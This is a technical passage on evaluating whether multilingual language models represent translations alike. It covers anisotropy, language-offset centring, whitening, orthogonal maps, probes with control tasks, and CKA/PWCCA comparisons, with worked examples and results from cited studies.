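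For most tests of translation equivalence, the best main score is retrieval accuracy in both directions, reported alongside the mean gap. If the gap is clear but retrieval is poor, the list of errors is often more informative than another statistic. Retrieving "gato" (cat) for "dog" suggests that the vectors capture the topic but not the exact meaning. Retrieving the same wrong word for many unrelated queries suggests that the word is a hub.

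## Removing language offsets and directions shared by all vectors

All of these scores start from cosine similarities, which two features of a model's vectors can distort. Anisotropy raises every cosine, including those of unrelated words. A language offset, the average displacement of one language's vectors from the average over all languages, moves every Spanish word away from every English word, including its translation. Simple arithmetic can remove much of either distortion, but each correction can also remove some information about meaning.

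### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model represents "dog" as (2, 1), "house" as (2, −1), "perro" as (−2, 1) and "casa" as (−2, −1). The first number depends only on the language and the second only on the meaning. "Dog" has a cosine of −0.6 with "perro" and −1 with "casa", so its translation is the closer of the two Spanish words. The cosines are the same for the other three words, so the mean gap is 0.4 and retrieval is perfect in both directions. But "dog" has a cosine of 0.6 with "house", so it is closer to an unrelated English word than to its translation.

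The average English vector is (2, 0) and the average Spanish vector is (−2, 0). Subtracting each language's average from its word vectors leaves (0, 1) for "dog" and "perro" and (0, −1) for "house" and "casa". "Dog" now has a cosine similarity of 1 with "perro" and −1 with "house".

Giving every original vector a third number, 10, adds anisotropy to the example. The cosine of "dog" is then 0.98 with "house", 0.92 with "perro" and 0.90 with "casa". The gap between the translation and the mismatched Spanish word shrinks from 0.4 to 0.02, although the differences between the vectors are unchanged.

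### Measuring anisotropy

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* measures anisotropy at each layer in two ways. The 2026 paper takes the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs, and also computes the mean-norm ratio, which divides the length of the average vector by the average length of the $M$ vectors:

$$\text{MNR}=\frac{\big\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \mathbf{h}_i\big\|}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\|\mathbf{h}_i\|}$$

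The ratio and the average cosine are both near 1 when all the vectors point in almost the same direction. If the vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine is roughly the square of the ratio, so a ratio of 0.9 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.8.

Whether an average cosine is high depends on the number of dimensions. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) illustrates this with random vectors that favour no direction. In 16 dimensions, 5 percent of random pairs have a cosine above 0.41, while in 4,096 dimensions, 5 percent have a cosine above only 0.026. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found that the average cosine between different prompts was about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. Even 0.2 is therefore far above chance, and raw cosines from different models are not comparable.

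The average cosine between random sentences in the same language also varies by language within one model. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*. In the last layer of multilingual BERT, the average was 0.49 for English and 0.69 for Swahili. In an existing version of XLM-R tuned on parallel data, it was 0.17 for English and 0.59 for Swahili.

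Anisotropy also makes similarity depend on text length. Suppose every token vector is the sum of a shared part and a token-specific part, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Averaging $n$ tokens leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks the specific part to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Two unrelated texts of $n$ tokens then have a cosine of $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 for one token, 0.91 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) tested this on four models of computer code. The ratio of the texts' lengths alone explained 52 to 75 percent of the variance in how close other programming languages seemed to be to Python. A human language that the tokenizer splits into many pieces could seem close to English for the same reason.

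A few dimensions with extreme values often cause most of the anisotropy. Dimension $k$ contributes $u_k v_k/(\|\mathbf{u}\|\|\mathbf{v}\|)$ to the cosine of $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, so averaging this over random pairs identifies the dimensions responsible. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for four English models and found that a single dimension supplied about 99 percent of the average cosine in two of XLNet's later layers. Hämmerl and colleagues found that random sentence pairs in XLM-R had an average cosine of 0.92 at layer 8, of which dimension 588 contributed 0.77.

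An extreme dimension does less harm if its value is nearly constant, because it raises all cosines by a similar amount. If its value varies widely, it can determine which pairs have high cosines. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3 percent of the variance in the old ones. The average cosine may not reveal this problem, because a dimension can average zero and still vary far more than the rest. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) therefore call the average cosine a flawed measure of isotropy, which they define as equal variance in every dimension.

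In decoders, researchers should exclude the first token, whose activations are extreme, from the average before making any other correction. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found cosine similarities of about 1.000 for almost any word pair when the average included that token.

### The main corrections

The table applies the main corrections to the original two-dimensional example.

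| Correction | Vector for "dog" | Cosine with "perro" | Cosine with "house" | Cosine with "casa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | −0.6 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Global centring | (2, 1) | −0.6 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Centring per language | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Removing the top principal component | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Standardising dimensions | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Global centring subtracts the average of all vectors in all languages from each vector. It would remove the constant third number that represented anisotropy, but it would leave the two-dimensional vectors unchanged, because the English and Spanish offsets cancel out in the average. It can also remove meaning that all the test items share. If every item is an animal, for example, the average includes whatever the model represents about animals in general.

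Centring per language subtracts each language's own average, or centroid, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell$:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_{i,\ell}=\mathbf{h}_{i,\ell}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell$$

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, reasoned that frequent features of a language, such as its function words, dominate the average of its sentence vectors, or centroid, while the meanings of individual sentences mostly cancel out. The texts used for each language must have similar topics. If the English centroid comes from legal texts and the Spanish one from sports reports, subtracting the centroids removes a difference in topic as well as in language.

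Languages can also differ in how spread out their vectors are, and subtracting an average does not change this. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, therefore modelled the hidden states of two decoders, mGPT and BLOOM, using both an average and a covariance for each language. The languages were easiest to tell apart in the first and last layers, so the correction may affect scores most in those layers.

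Removing top principal components starts with global centring. The researcher then finds the directions $\mathbf{p}_1,\dots,\mathbf{p}_k$ along which the vectors vary most and subtracts each vector's component in those directions:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}=(\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}})-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big((\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}})\cdot\mathbf{p}_j\big)\,\mathbf{p}_j$$

The method works in the example because language varies more than meaning. If "dog" were (1, 2), "house" (1, −2), "perro" (−1, 2) and "casa" (−1, −2), the top component would encode meaning. Removing it would leave "dog" and "house" with the same vector, and "dog" and "perro" pointing in opposite directions. *SHIFT* (2026) describes a variant that finds the strongest directions separately for each language and removes them from that language's vectors. This could also remove meaning, since some of those directions may encode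 the most common topics in the sample.

Standardising subtracts each dimension's average and divides by its standard deviation, so an extreme dimension counts no more than any other. This also enlarges dimensions that barely vary, which may contain mostly noise. In the example, it reduces the influence of language without eliminating it. Whitening also removes correlations between dimensions, which gives every direction the same variance.

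Another option is to rank the numbers within each vector and compare the ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values without requiring an average from other data. Xu and Koehn (2021), in *Cross-Lingual BERT Contextual Embedding Space Mapping with Isotropic and Isometric Conditions*, alternate between scaling a language's vectors to length 1 and subtracting their average, until the vectors have length 1 and an average of zero. They do this before fitting a rotation between languages because some languages' vectors are more anisotropic than others. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) uses LEACE, which changes vectors as little as possible while preventing linear classifiers from identifying a chosen property, here the language.

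### Effects on real models

Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by measuring how well the cosines of English word pairs matched human ratings after each one. Standardising worked best, improving every layer except some early ones in BERT. Subtracting the average helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the extreme dimensions varied too much. Removing seven principal components left the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa with poor scores. Using ranks helped in every layer, though often less than standardising.

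Libovický and colleagues tested centring per language on 3,000 news sentences in six languages. Average accuracy in retrieving translations rose from 77.6 to 83.8 percent in multilingual BERT and from 88.3 to 92.3 percent in XLM-R. After centring, a linear classifier could still identify the language of 85 percent of sentences in multilingual BERT, down from 96 percent. In both models, the centred cosine between an English sentence and its machine translation into German had almost no correlation with how much correction the translation needed, so centring did not make the cosine sensitive to small errors of meaning.

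Hämmerl and colleagues tried stronger corrections on a retrieval task that matches sentences in 36 languages with English.

| Model and correction | Average cosine of random pairs | Retrieval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, none | 0.92 | 50.4 |
| XLM-R, 18 large dimensions set to zero | 0.47 | 60.1 |
| XLM-R, whitening | 0.00 | 70.0 |
| Multilingual BERT, none | 0.73 | 37.5 |
| Multilingual BERT, whitening | 0.00 | 45.1 |
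| XLM-R tuned on parallel data, none | 0.35 | 85.2 |
| XLM-R tuned on parallel data, whitening | 0.00 | 87.4 |

Whitening eliminated the anisotropy in all three models, but large differences in accuracy remained, so anisotropy was only part of the problem. Corrections can also hurt performance. Setting one large dimension of XLM-R to zero slightly lowered its score on a second search task, and whitening slightly reduced the tuned model's agreement with human similarity ratings.

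The clearest figures for recent decoders come from Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*. They compared English image descriptions with their translations into ten languages and averaged the results over the models' middle layers.

| Model | Matched cosine | Mismatched cosine | Gap | Retrieval accuracy (%) |
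|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, uncorrected | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 97.1 |
| InternVL3.5, centred per language | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 99.98 |
| Qwen3-VL, uncorrected | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, centred per language | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 99.97 |

The matched cosines fell, but the mismatched ones fell much further. Centring makes a language's vectors average about zero, so random pairs will have an average cosine near zero in almost any model. The matched cosine is therefore more informative. Before centring, the gap between matched and mismatched cosines was half as large in Qwen3-VL as in InternVL3.5, but afterwards it was slightly larger in Qwen3-VL.

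### Estimating averages on separate items

If a researcher computes the averages from the test items, the centred vectors of each language add up to zero. The dot products of every English vector with every Spanish vector then also add up to zero, so with $n$ pairs the average mismatched product is $-1/(n-1)$ times the average matched product. With 100 pairs, this adds only about 1 percent to the gap. With two pairs, the two averages are opposites, which is why the corrected cosines in the example are 1 and −1.

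Whitening can fail completely when there are fewer vectors than dimensions, because whitening them with their own covariance then usually gives every pair the same cosine. For 100 English and 100 Spanish words in a model with 1,024 dimensions, that cosine is −1/199 for translations and unrelated words alike. Even with more vectors than dimensions, whitening can fit peculiarities of the test set. Hämmerl and colleagues used the test sentences both to fit their whitening and to choose the 18 dimensions, so their gains may be somewhat too high.

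Libovický and colleagues kept the two sets of data separate by computing their centroids from Wikipedia and testing on news. Zheng and colleagues used 2,085 descriptions for the centroids and 2,061 others for the corrected scores. The items used to estimate the centroids should be of the same kind as the test items, use the same extraction rule and cover the same topics in each language. For example, a centroid computed from full sentences would be a poor correction for single words. When items are scarce, a researcher can estimate the centroids on one half, test on the other, and then swap the halves.

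### Concept and language in NLLB-200

The most detailed evidence on language offsets in word vectors comes from Mathewson's study of NLLB-200, which first appeared in March 2026 and in a revised version that November. Mathewson describes the vector for concept $c$ in language $\ell$ as a sum:

$$\mathbf{e}_{c,\ell}=\bar{\mathbf{e}}+\boldsymbol{\mu}_c+\boldsymbol{\lambda}_\ell+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_{c,\ell}$$

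For "perro", $\bar{\mathbf{e}}$ is the average of all the vectors, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ is what words for "dog" have in common across languages, $\boldsymbol{\lambda}_\ell$ is the Spanish offset, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_{c,\ell}$ is what remains. Because every concept has a word in every language, the variance divides exactly into three shares.

| Input | Concept | Language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
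| Bare word | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| Word in a carrier sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

The carrier sentence was the English "I saw a ___ near the river", with the word from the other language in the gap. This shared context removed most of the offset before any correction. NLLB-200 also receives a source-language tag, so some of the offset between bare words may come from the tag.

The remainder is partly systematic. In the carrier sentence, the remainders of related concepts such as "man" and "woman" had an average cosine of 0.17 within a language, compared with about zero for unrelated concepts. Centring per language doesn't remove such differences, because they vary by concept.

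The next table shows how centring changed Mathewson's ratio of the distance between concepts to the distance between translations. Distance here is 1 minus the cosine, and each concept's position is its average over all languages.

| Input | Uncorrected | Centred per language |
|---|---|---|
| Bare word, all language pairs | 1.15 | 2.46 |
| Bare word, different scripts only | 1.15 | 2.60 |
| Carrier sentence, all language pairs | 2.25 | 2.69 |
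| Carrier sentence, different scripts only | 2.47 | 2.94 |

Shuffling the labels gave a ratio of 1.01, so bare words were barely separated by concept before centring. Global centring raised their ratio only to 1.76, because the language offsets still kept translations apart.

Mathewson also followed 39 of the 135 languages through the encoder's 12 layers, using the carrier sentence. The average cosine between translations rose from 0.35 at the first layer to 0.86 at the eleventh, then fell to 0.80 at the last. The centred ratio rose most steeply at the seventh layer and still rose slightly between the last two, from 3.89 to 4.01. Between those two layers, the distance between translations grew by 45 percent and the distance between different concepts by 47 percent, so the falling cosine did not mean that the model separated concepts less well. Pronouns and verbs accounted for most of the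 fall, while nouns that fit the carrier sentence, such as "dog" and "tree", were most similar across languages at the last layer.

Word classes still differed clearly after Mathewson removed the overall average and the top three principal components. The average cosine across languages was highest for people (0.77) and lowest for pronouns (0.45), with natural phenomena at 0.72, animals at 0.60, body parts at 0.55 and actions at 0.54. Word class explained 25 percent of the variance between concepts. The ranking of the concepts is more dependable than any single cosine value, because it hardly changed whether zero or ten components were removed (rank correlations were at least 0.98), while the average cosine fell from 0.72 with no components removed to 0.58 with three.

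These results may not carry over to general-purpose models. NLLB-200 learned to translate, and its single encoder serves every target language, so training favours vectors that represent meaning similarly across languages. Training a decoder only to predict the next token does not directly favour such vectors. Zheng and colleagues found large gains from centring in general-purpose decoders, but they compared descriptions of images, which are easier to match than single words.

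### Whether a correction reveals structure or creates it

Centring is defensible because it uses no information about which words are translations. It subtracts the same vector from every word vector in a language, so it cannot bring "perro" closer to "dog" without moving "casa" in the same way. Mathewson's results support this, since centring produced no separation when the pairing labels were shuffled.

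A model can also use the shared meaning without subtracting an offset. Units in later layers compute weighted sums of the numbers in a vector. In the two-dimensional example, a unit with weights of 0 and 1 would output 1 for both "dog" and "perro", even though their uncorrected cosine is −0.6. On this view, the offset interferes only with the researcher's cosine measurement. Results from Timkey and van Schijndel provide some support. Setting the dimensions that dominated the cosine to zero hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, although the gap between these dimensions' influence on cosine and their influence on predictions was smaller in BERT.

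The argument against centring is that the model works with uncorrected vectors, and the part that centring removes can affect its output. In the middle layers of InternVL3.5, Zheng and colleagues added a vector pointing from the Japanese, Korean or Vietnamese centroid towards the English one. Its length was only about 0.3 percent of that of the hidden states, but every answer switched to English. The offset therefore helps control which language the model writes, and two vectors that are identical after centring can still lead to different outputs.

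Whitening is harder to defend because it changes the relative importance of every direction and can magnify ones that the model barely uses. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rescaling to the vectors that three decoders use to score possible output words. Directions for unrelated language contrasts, such as English to French and German to Swedish, were then nearly at right angles. The paper acknowledges that whitening alone can produce this result in a space with many dimensions, so it bases its conclusions on the exceptions, which tended to involve related languages.

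Centring per language with separately estimated averages is the best default. Matches found after centring support the claim that translations match once the language is known, which is weaker than the claim that they match in the model's own space. Libovický and colleagues call centring an "oracle" experiment because the researcher has to supply the language of each text. Papers should also report the uncorrected scores, and apply the same correction to the shuffled pairs and the untrained copy of the model. If standardising or whitening changes the conclusion, the result depends on how much weight the researcher gives to each direction.

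## Fitted maps, trained probes and whole-space comparisons

Some tests go further than centring and learn from translation pairs. A researcher can fit a map that carries English vectors onto Spanish ones, or train a classifier to recognise translations. Both can find matches that cosine similarity misses, because the vectors for two languages may be arranged in the same way but point in different directions. But the map or classifier can memorise the pairs it was trained on, and then its score is weak evidence about what the model represents.

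### The orthogonal map

Suppose a model represents "dog" as (1, 0), "house" as (0, 1), "perro" as (0, 1) and "casa" as (−1, 0). Each English word has a cosine of 0 with its translation, and the cosines of the two mismatched pairs also average 0, so the mean gap is zero. Yet "dog" and "house" are at right angles, as are "perro" and "casa", and rotating the English vectors 90 degrees counterclockwise maps each one exactly onto its translation.

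Researchers began fitting linear maps between languages in 2013, using fixed word vectors and a seed dictionary (a list of known translations). *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) recounts that in 2015 others restricted the maps to rotations and reflections. These orthogonal maps preserve all lengths and angles.

To find the best one, put the $n$ English training vectors in the rows of a matrix $X$ and their translations in the same rows of $Y$. The map is a square matrix $W$ with $W^\top W=I$ that minimises the sum of squared distances between mapped words and their translations:

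$$\|XW-Y\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(W^\top X^\top Y)$$

The first two terms don't depend on $W$, because the map preserves lengths. The best $W$ is therefore the one with the largest trace in the last term. The singular value decomposition writes $X^\top Y$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ has non-negative numbers $\sigma_k$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Substituting this gives

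$$\mathrm{tr}(W^\top U\Sigma V^\top)=\sum_k z_{kk}\,\sigma_k,\qquad Z=V^\top W^\top U$$

$Z$ is also orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity matrix, which gives the solution $W=UV^\top$.

The full test has four steps:

1. Divide the dictionary into training and test words.
2. Centre each language with averages from the training words only, as *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* does.
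3. Fit $W$ to the training pairs, using vectors from the layer under test.
4. Multiply the English test vectors by $W$ and measure retrieval accuracy among the Spanish candidates.

### Why the test words must be new

An orthogonal map can fit a wrong dictionary perfectly. If the dictionary in the example pairs "dog" with "casa" and "house" with "perro", a reflection that flips the sign of the first number sends both English words exactly to these wrong translations. The mistake shows up only when the map is tested on a new word. If "water" is (0.6, −0.8) and "agua" is (0.8, 0.6), the map fitted to the correct dictionary sends "water" exactly to "agua", while the map fitted to the wrong one sends it to (−0.6, −0.8), almost the opposite direction from "agua".

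The problem is worse for an unrestricted linear map, which can stretch the space as well as turn it. With no more pairs than dimensions, and no English vector that is a combination of the others, the matrix

$$W=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}Y$$

gives $XW=Y$ exactly, whatever $Y$ contains. In a model with 768 dimensions, an unrestricted map can therefore fit 768 random word pairs without error.

Orthogonal maps have less freedom, because they can fit perfectly only if the angles between the English word vectors equal those between their partners. But unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so almost any pairing comes close to meeting this condition. When an orthogonal map is fitted to pairs of random unit vectors, the average cosine of the training pairs is about 0.75 with as many pairs as dimensions, and about 0.2 with 16 times as many. High similarity between training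 pairs is therefore not evidence of equivalence.

With few pairs, part of the rotation is also arbitrary, because the pairs don't constrain some directions. This may do little harm. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) fits rotations from other languages to English inside a multilingual model. The arbitrary directions carried at most 1.7 percent of a held-out vector, and choosing the best-fitting rotation that was closest to the identity hardly changed the results.

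A test word is not really new if the training list contains another form of it. In the MUSE dictionaries, for example, the French-Spanish test list includes "perdent" (they lose), and the training list includes another form of "perdre" (to lose). *Don't Forget the Long Tail!* explains that a method that has memorised the Spanish verb only needs to choose the right ending. The paper's own dictionaries avoid this by putting all forms of a word in the same part, with 60 percent of words for training and 20 percent each for development and testing. They also include rare forms, which were much harder to translate with fixed word vectors. From Catalan to Portuguese, accuracy was 83 percent for the 10,000 most frequent words and 40 percent for words ranked between 200,000 and 300,000.

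The experiment in *Right Tool, Right Job* (Wasserman and Beauchemin, 2026) has several of these problems. The paper trained a small French model and fitted a rotation from its input embeddings to those of the English model GPT-2. It fitted the rotation, which has 768 dimensions, on 194 word pairs and tested it on 48 others. The correct translation ranked first for 69 percent of test words, averaged over five training runs. But the pairs came from only 73 dictionary entries, and the paper doesn't report keeping forms of the same word together when splitting the pairs. Its test examples include both "révéler" (reveal) and "révélé" (revealed). A random rotation also scored 11.5 percent, three times the stated chance level of 3.8 percent, and that chance level corresponds to 26 candidates, not 48. The result probably reflects some real similarity, but 69 percent is a poor estimate of how much.

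### Trained classifiers and control tasks

Instead of fitting a map, a researcher can train a probe to decide whether two vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ belong to translations. The simplest probe is a linear classifier on the two vectors joined end to end, which computes a score $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{v}$. This can't work if the mismatched pairs are made by shuffling the matched ones, because every word then appears once in a matched pair and once in a mismatched pair, so the average score is the same for both groups.

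The probe needs a term that depends on the combination of the two words, such as

$$P(\text{translation})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{u}^\top A\,\mathbf{v}+b)}}$$

Here training sets the matrix $A$ and the number $b$. If $A$ is orthogonal and the vectors have length 1, then $\mathbf{u}^\top A\mathbf{v}$ is the cosine after mapping. But $A$ can be any matrix, and with 1,024-dimensional vectors it has more than a million adjustable entries, so the probe can memorise thousands of pairs.

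Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe memorises. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an English model. For the control task, they assigned each word a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

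| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the large network could learn random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

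For translations, the equivalent control is a randomly paired dictionary. The researcher pairs each English word with a random Spanish word, trains the probe on these pairs, and compares its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the real dictionary. Unlike in the usual shuffled baseline, the shuffling happens before training, so the probe has a chance to learn the false pairs.

In Hewitt and Liang's control task, memorisation helps a probe only on words that also occurred in training. If the test words are new, a probe trained on random pairs must score at chance, because nothing it learned can predict another random pairing. A score above chance then means that information has leaked between the training and test lists. To measure memorisation, the researcher has to test the training pairs again in new sentences.

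Control tasks have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve them by returning whatever label a word had in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. The method is still common. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses it, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That goes a little too far, because selectivity also depends on how easily a probe can identify individual words from their vectors, and high accuracy on words not seen in training is better evidence.

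### Recovering translations without training on pairs

Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, recovered translations from multilingual BERT without training anything on translation pairs. They tested translation from English into 11 languages, using only pairs in which each word is a single token. Their linear method takes the embedding of an English word, subtracts the English average and adds the average of the target language. The predicted translation is the word whose embedding best matches the result. Their non-linear method has the model fill in the blank after a prompt such as "The word 'dog' in Spanish is:".

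| Method | Translation ranked first (%) | Translation in the top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Words nearest to the English word | 3.6 | 24.4 |
| Swapping language averages | 10.5 | 46.3 |
| Asking in a sentence | 44.9 | 70.3 |

Gonen and colleagues conclude that most of the model's knowledge of translations is not linearly decodable. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the two methods differ in more than linearity. One method gives the model a sentence that names the target language, and uses all 12 layers. The linear method uses only the embeddings from which the model's output is chosen, and it had to find the word in the model's whole vocabulary, which contains English synonyms and translations into other languages. A map fitted to translation pairs at a middle layer might recover more, although results differ between studies on which layers of this model match translations best.

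In a second experiment, they trained linear classifiers to identify a word's language, removed the directions that the classifiers used, and repeated this 20 times. They then had the model predict words from the altered vectors of English words. The share of English words among its top 50 predictions fell from 77 to 33 percent, but the average similarity between the original word and the top ten predictions fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. For "mother", the new predictions included the Russian and Greek words for mother. Removing these directions therefore removes much of the language information without destroying the meaning.

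### CKA and PWCCA

Other measures compare two whole spaces without fitting a map to use on new words. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether sentences that are similar to each other in English have translations that are similar to each other in Spanish. After centring each language, the researcher computes the dot product $K_{ij}$ of every two English sentences and the dot product $L_{ij}$ of their translations. CKA measures how well the two tables agree:

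$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

The calculation never compares an English vector with a Spanish one, so the two can even come from models with different numbers of dimensions.

Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) looks for a weighted sum of the numbers in the English vectors that correlates as strongly as possible with a weighted sum of the numbers in the Spanish ones. It then looks for further such pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is a weighted average of the correlations $\rho_k$:

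$$\mathrm{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_k\alpha_k\rho_k}{\sum_k\alpha_k}$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is larger for sums that account for more of one language's original vectors, so swapping the languages can change the score slightly.

Each test ignores different ways in which the two languages' vectors can differ:

| Test | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|
| Raw cosine | Vector length |
| Cosine after centring per language | Vector length and language offset |
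| Cosine after centring and a fitted orthogonal map | The same, and any rotation or reflection |
| CKA | Language offset, rotation, reflection and overall scale |
| Correlations in PWCCA | Language offset and any invertible linear map, including stretching |

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove that stretching the distances in a space can lower CKA even if their order, and therefore every nearest neighbour, stays the same. In extreme cases CKA comes close to zero. CKA is stricter than retrieval in this respect, but a few directions with very high variance can dominate it, so a high value doesn't guarantee that individual sentences match.

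Neither measure is zero for unrelated sentences. In the example with "dog" and "house", CKA is 1 for the correct dictionary and also for the wrong one, because after centring, any two items are simply opposites. Shi and colleagues give the exact average over all shuffles of $n$ items:

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the variance along a space's $k$-th principal component, and $D$ is the number of dimensions the space effectively uses. If both languages effectively use 50 dimensions, shuffled pairs have an average CKA of 0.51 with 100 sentences and 0.05 with 1,000. A language with a small test set could therefore seem better aligned than one with a large test set. A debiased version of CKA averages exactly zero for shuffled pairs.

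PWCCA needs even more data. As with the unrestricted linear map, when there are no more sentences than dimensions, some combination of the dimensions can usually match any pattern, so every correlation is 1 even for shuffled pairs. For unrelated data with $d$ dimensions in each language and $n$ sentence pairs, the average squared correlation is about $d/(n-1)$, or 0.10 with 2,048 dimensions and the 20,000 pairs that Leino and Tiedemann used.

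In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) recommend correcting any such measure by shuffling. They shuffle the pairs 200 times, take the threshold $\tau$ that about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score $s$ to $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or to zero if it is below the threshold. In their comparison of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for overlap between nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that better models are more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in the whole space. Shi and colleagues dispute this conclusion because the correction was applied to the best score over all layers, and the chance level of that score grows with the effective number of dimensions. Both papers support using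 a shuffled baseline when comparing models of different sizes.

### Aligning models that never shared a language

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, applied CKA and fitted maps to nine small decoders, each trained on a single language. The languages included English, French, Chinese and Arabic. The models shared an architecture but had separate vocabularies, weights and training texts. They estimate that English made up at most about 0.1 percent of the text for the other languages.

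On FLORES sentences, the last layers of two models had an average CKA of 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for shuffled pairs. For aligned words within the sentences, the values were only 0.38 and 0.03. CKA rose with the amount of training text and was higher for languages with similar syntax. Five larger models from different research groups gave similar results, averaging 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled pairs.

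Zhou and colleagues then fitted maps on about 4,000 parallel sentences for each language pair and tested them on about 1,000 others. These are the averages for the last layer:

| Map | Retrieval accuracy (%) | Mean squared error | CKA after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 2.258 | 0.713 |
| Orthogonal | 88.7 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Linear with an offset | 81.4 | 0.439 | 0.762 |
| Small neural network | 80.9 | 0.456 | 0.760 |

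In the first two rows, a rotation raises retrieval from almost nothing to 88.7 percent but leaves CKA unchanged. The more flexible maps have smaller errors on new sentences, so they haven't simply memorised the training pairs, yet they retrieve fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these maps reduce the error by stretching the space, which distorts the angles that cosine retrieval depends on.

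The fit was far from exact even where retrieval was best. At layer 8, the map found nearly all French translations of English sentences, but for English paired with four other languages, the remaining error was 79 to 93 percent as large as the target vectors. If the mapped and target vectors have equal lengths, this corresponds to a typical cosine of only about 0.6 to 0.7. Retrieval succeeded despite this error because the vectors of unrelated sentences were even further from the mapped vectors.

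The rotations also transferred factual information between models. The researchers asked a model of another language for a country's capital, and replaced its hidden state for that country with the English model's rotated hidden state for a different country. In five languages, this raised the probability of the inserted country's capital in 66 to 85 percent of cases. Inserting the second model's own hidden state for that country did so in 76 to 98 percent of cases, and inserting a random vector did so in about half. A rise in probability doesn't mean that the capital became the model's top answer, although the paper describes the prediction as flipping. The researchers also used the results to choose the best starting layer for each language, which makes the figures somewhat too high.

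These models can't have a shared space, because they have no weights or vocabulary in common. A map can still match their sentences, probably because different languages describe the same world in similar ways. A successful map between English and Spanish inside a multilingual model therefore shows that the two languages have similar structure, but not that the model represents them in the same space.

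Evidence for a shared space has to come from retrieval without the map, so papers should always report that result alongside the mapped one. In the word test by Cao and colleagues, mapping with a rotation raised multilingual BERT's accuracy only modestly, so most of its correct matches could be found without the map. Almost all the correct matches in the separately trained models depended on the map.

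### What a second language changes in English

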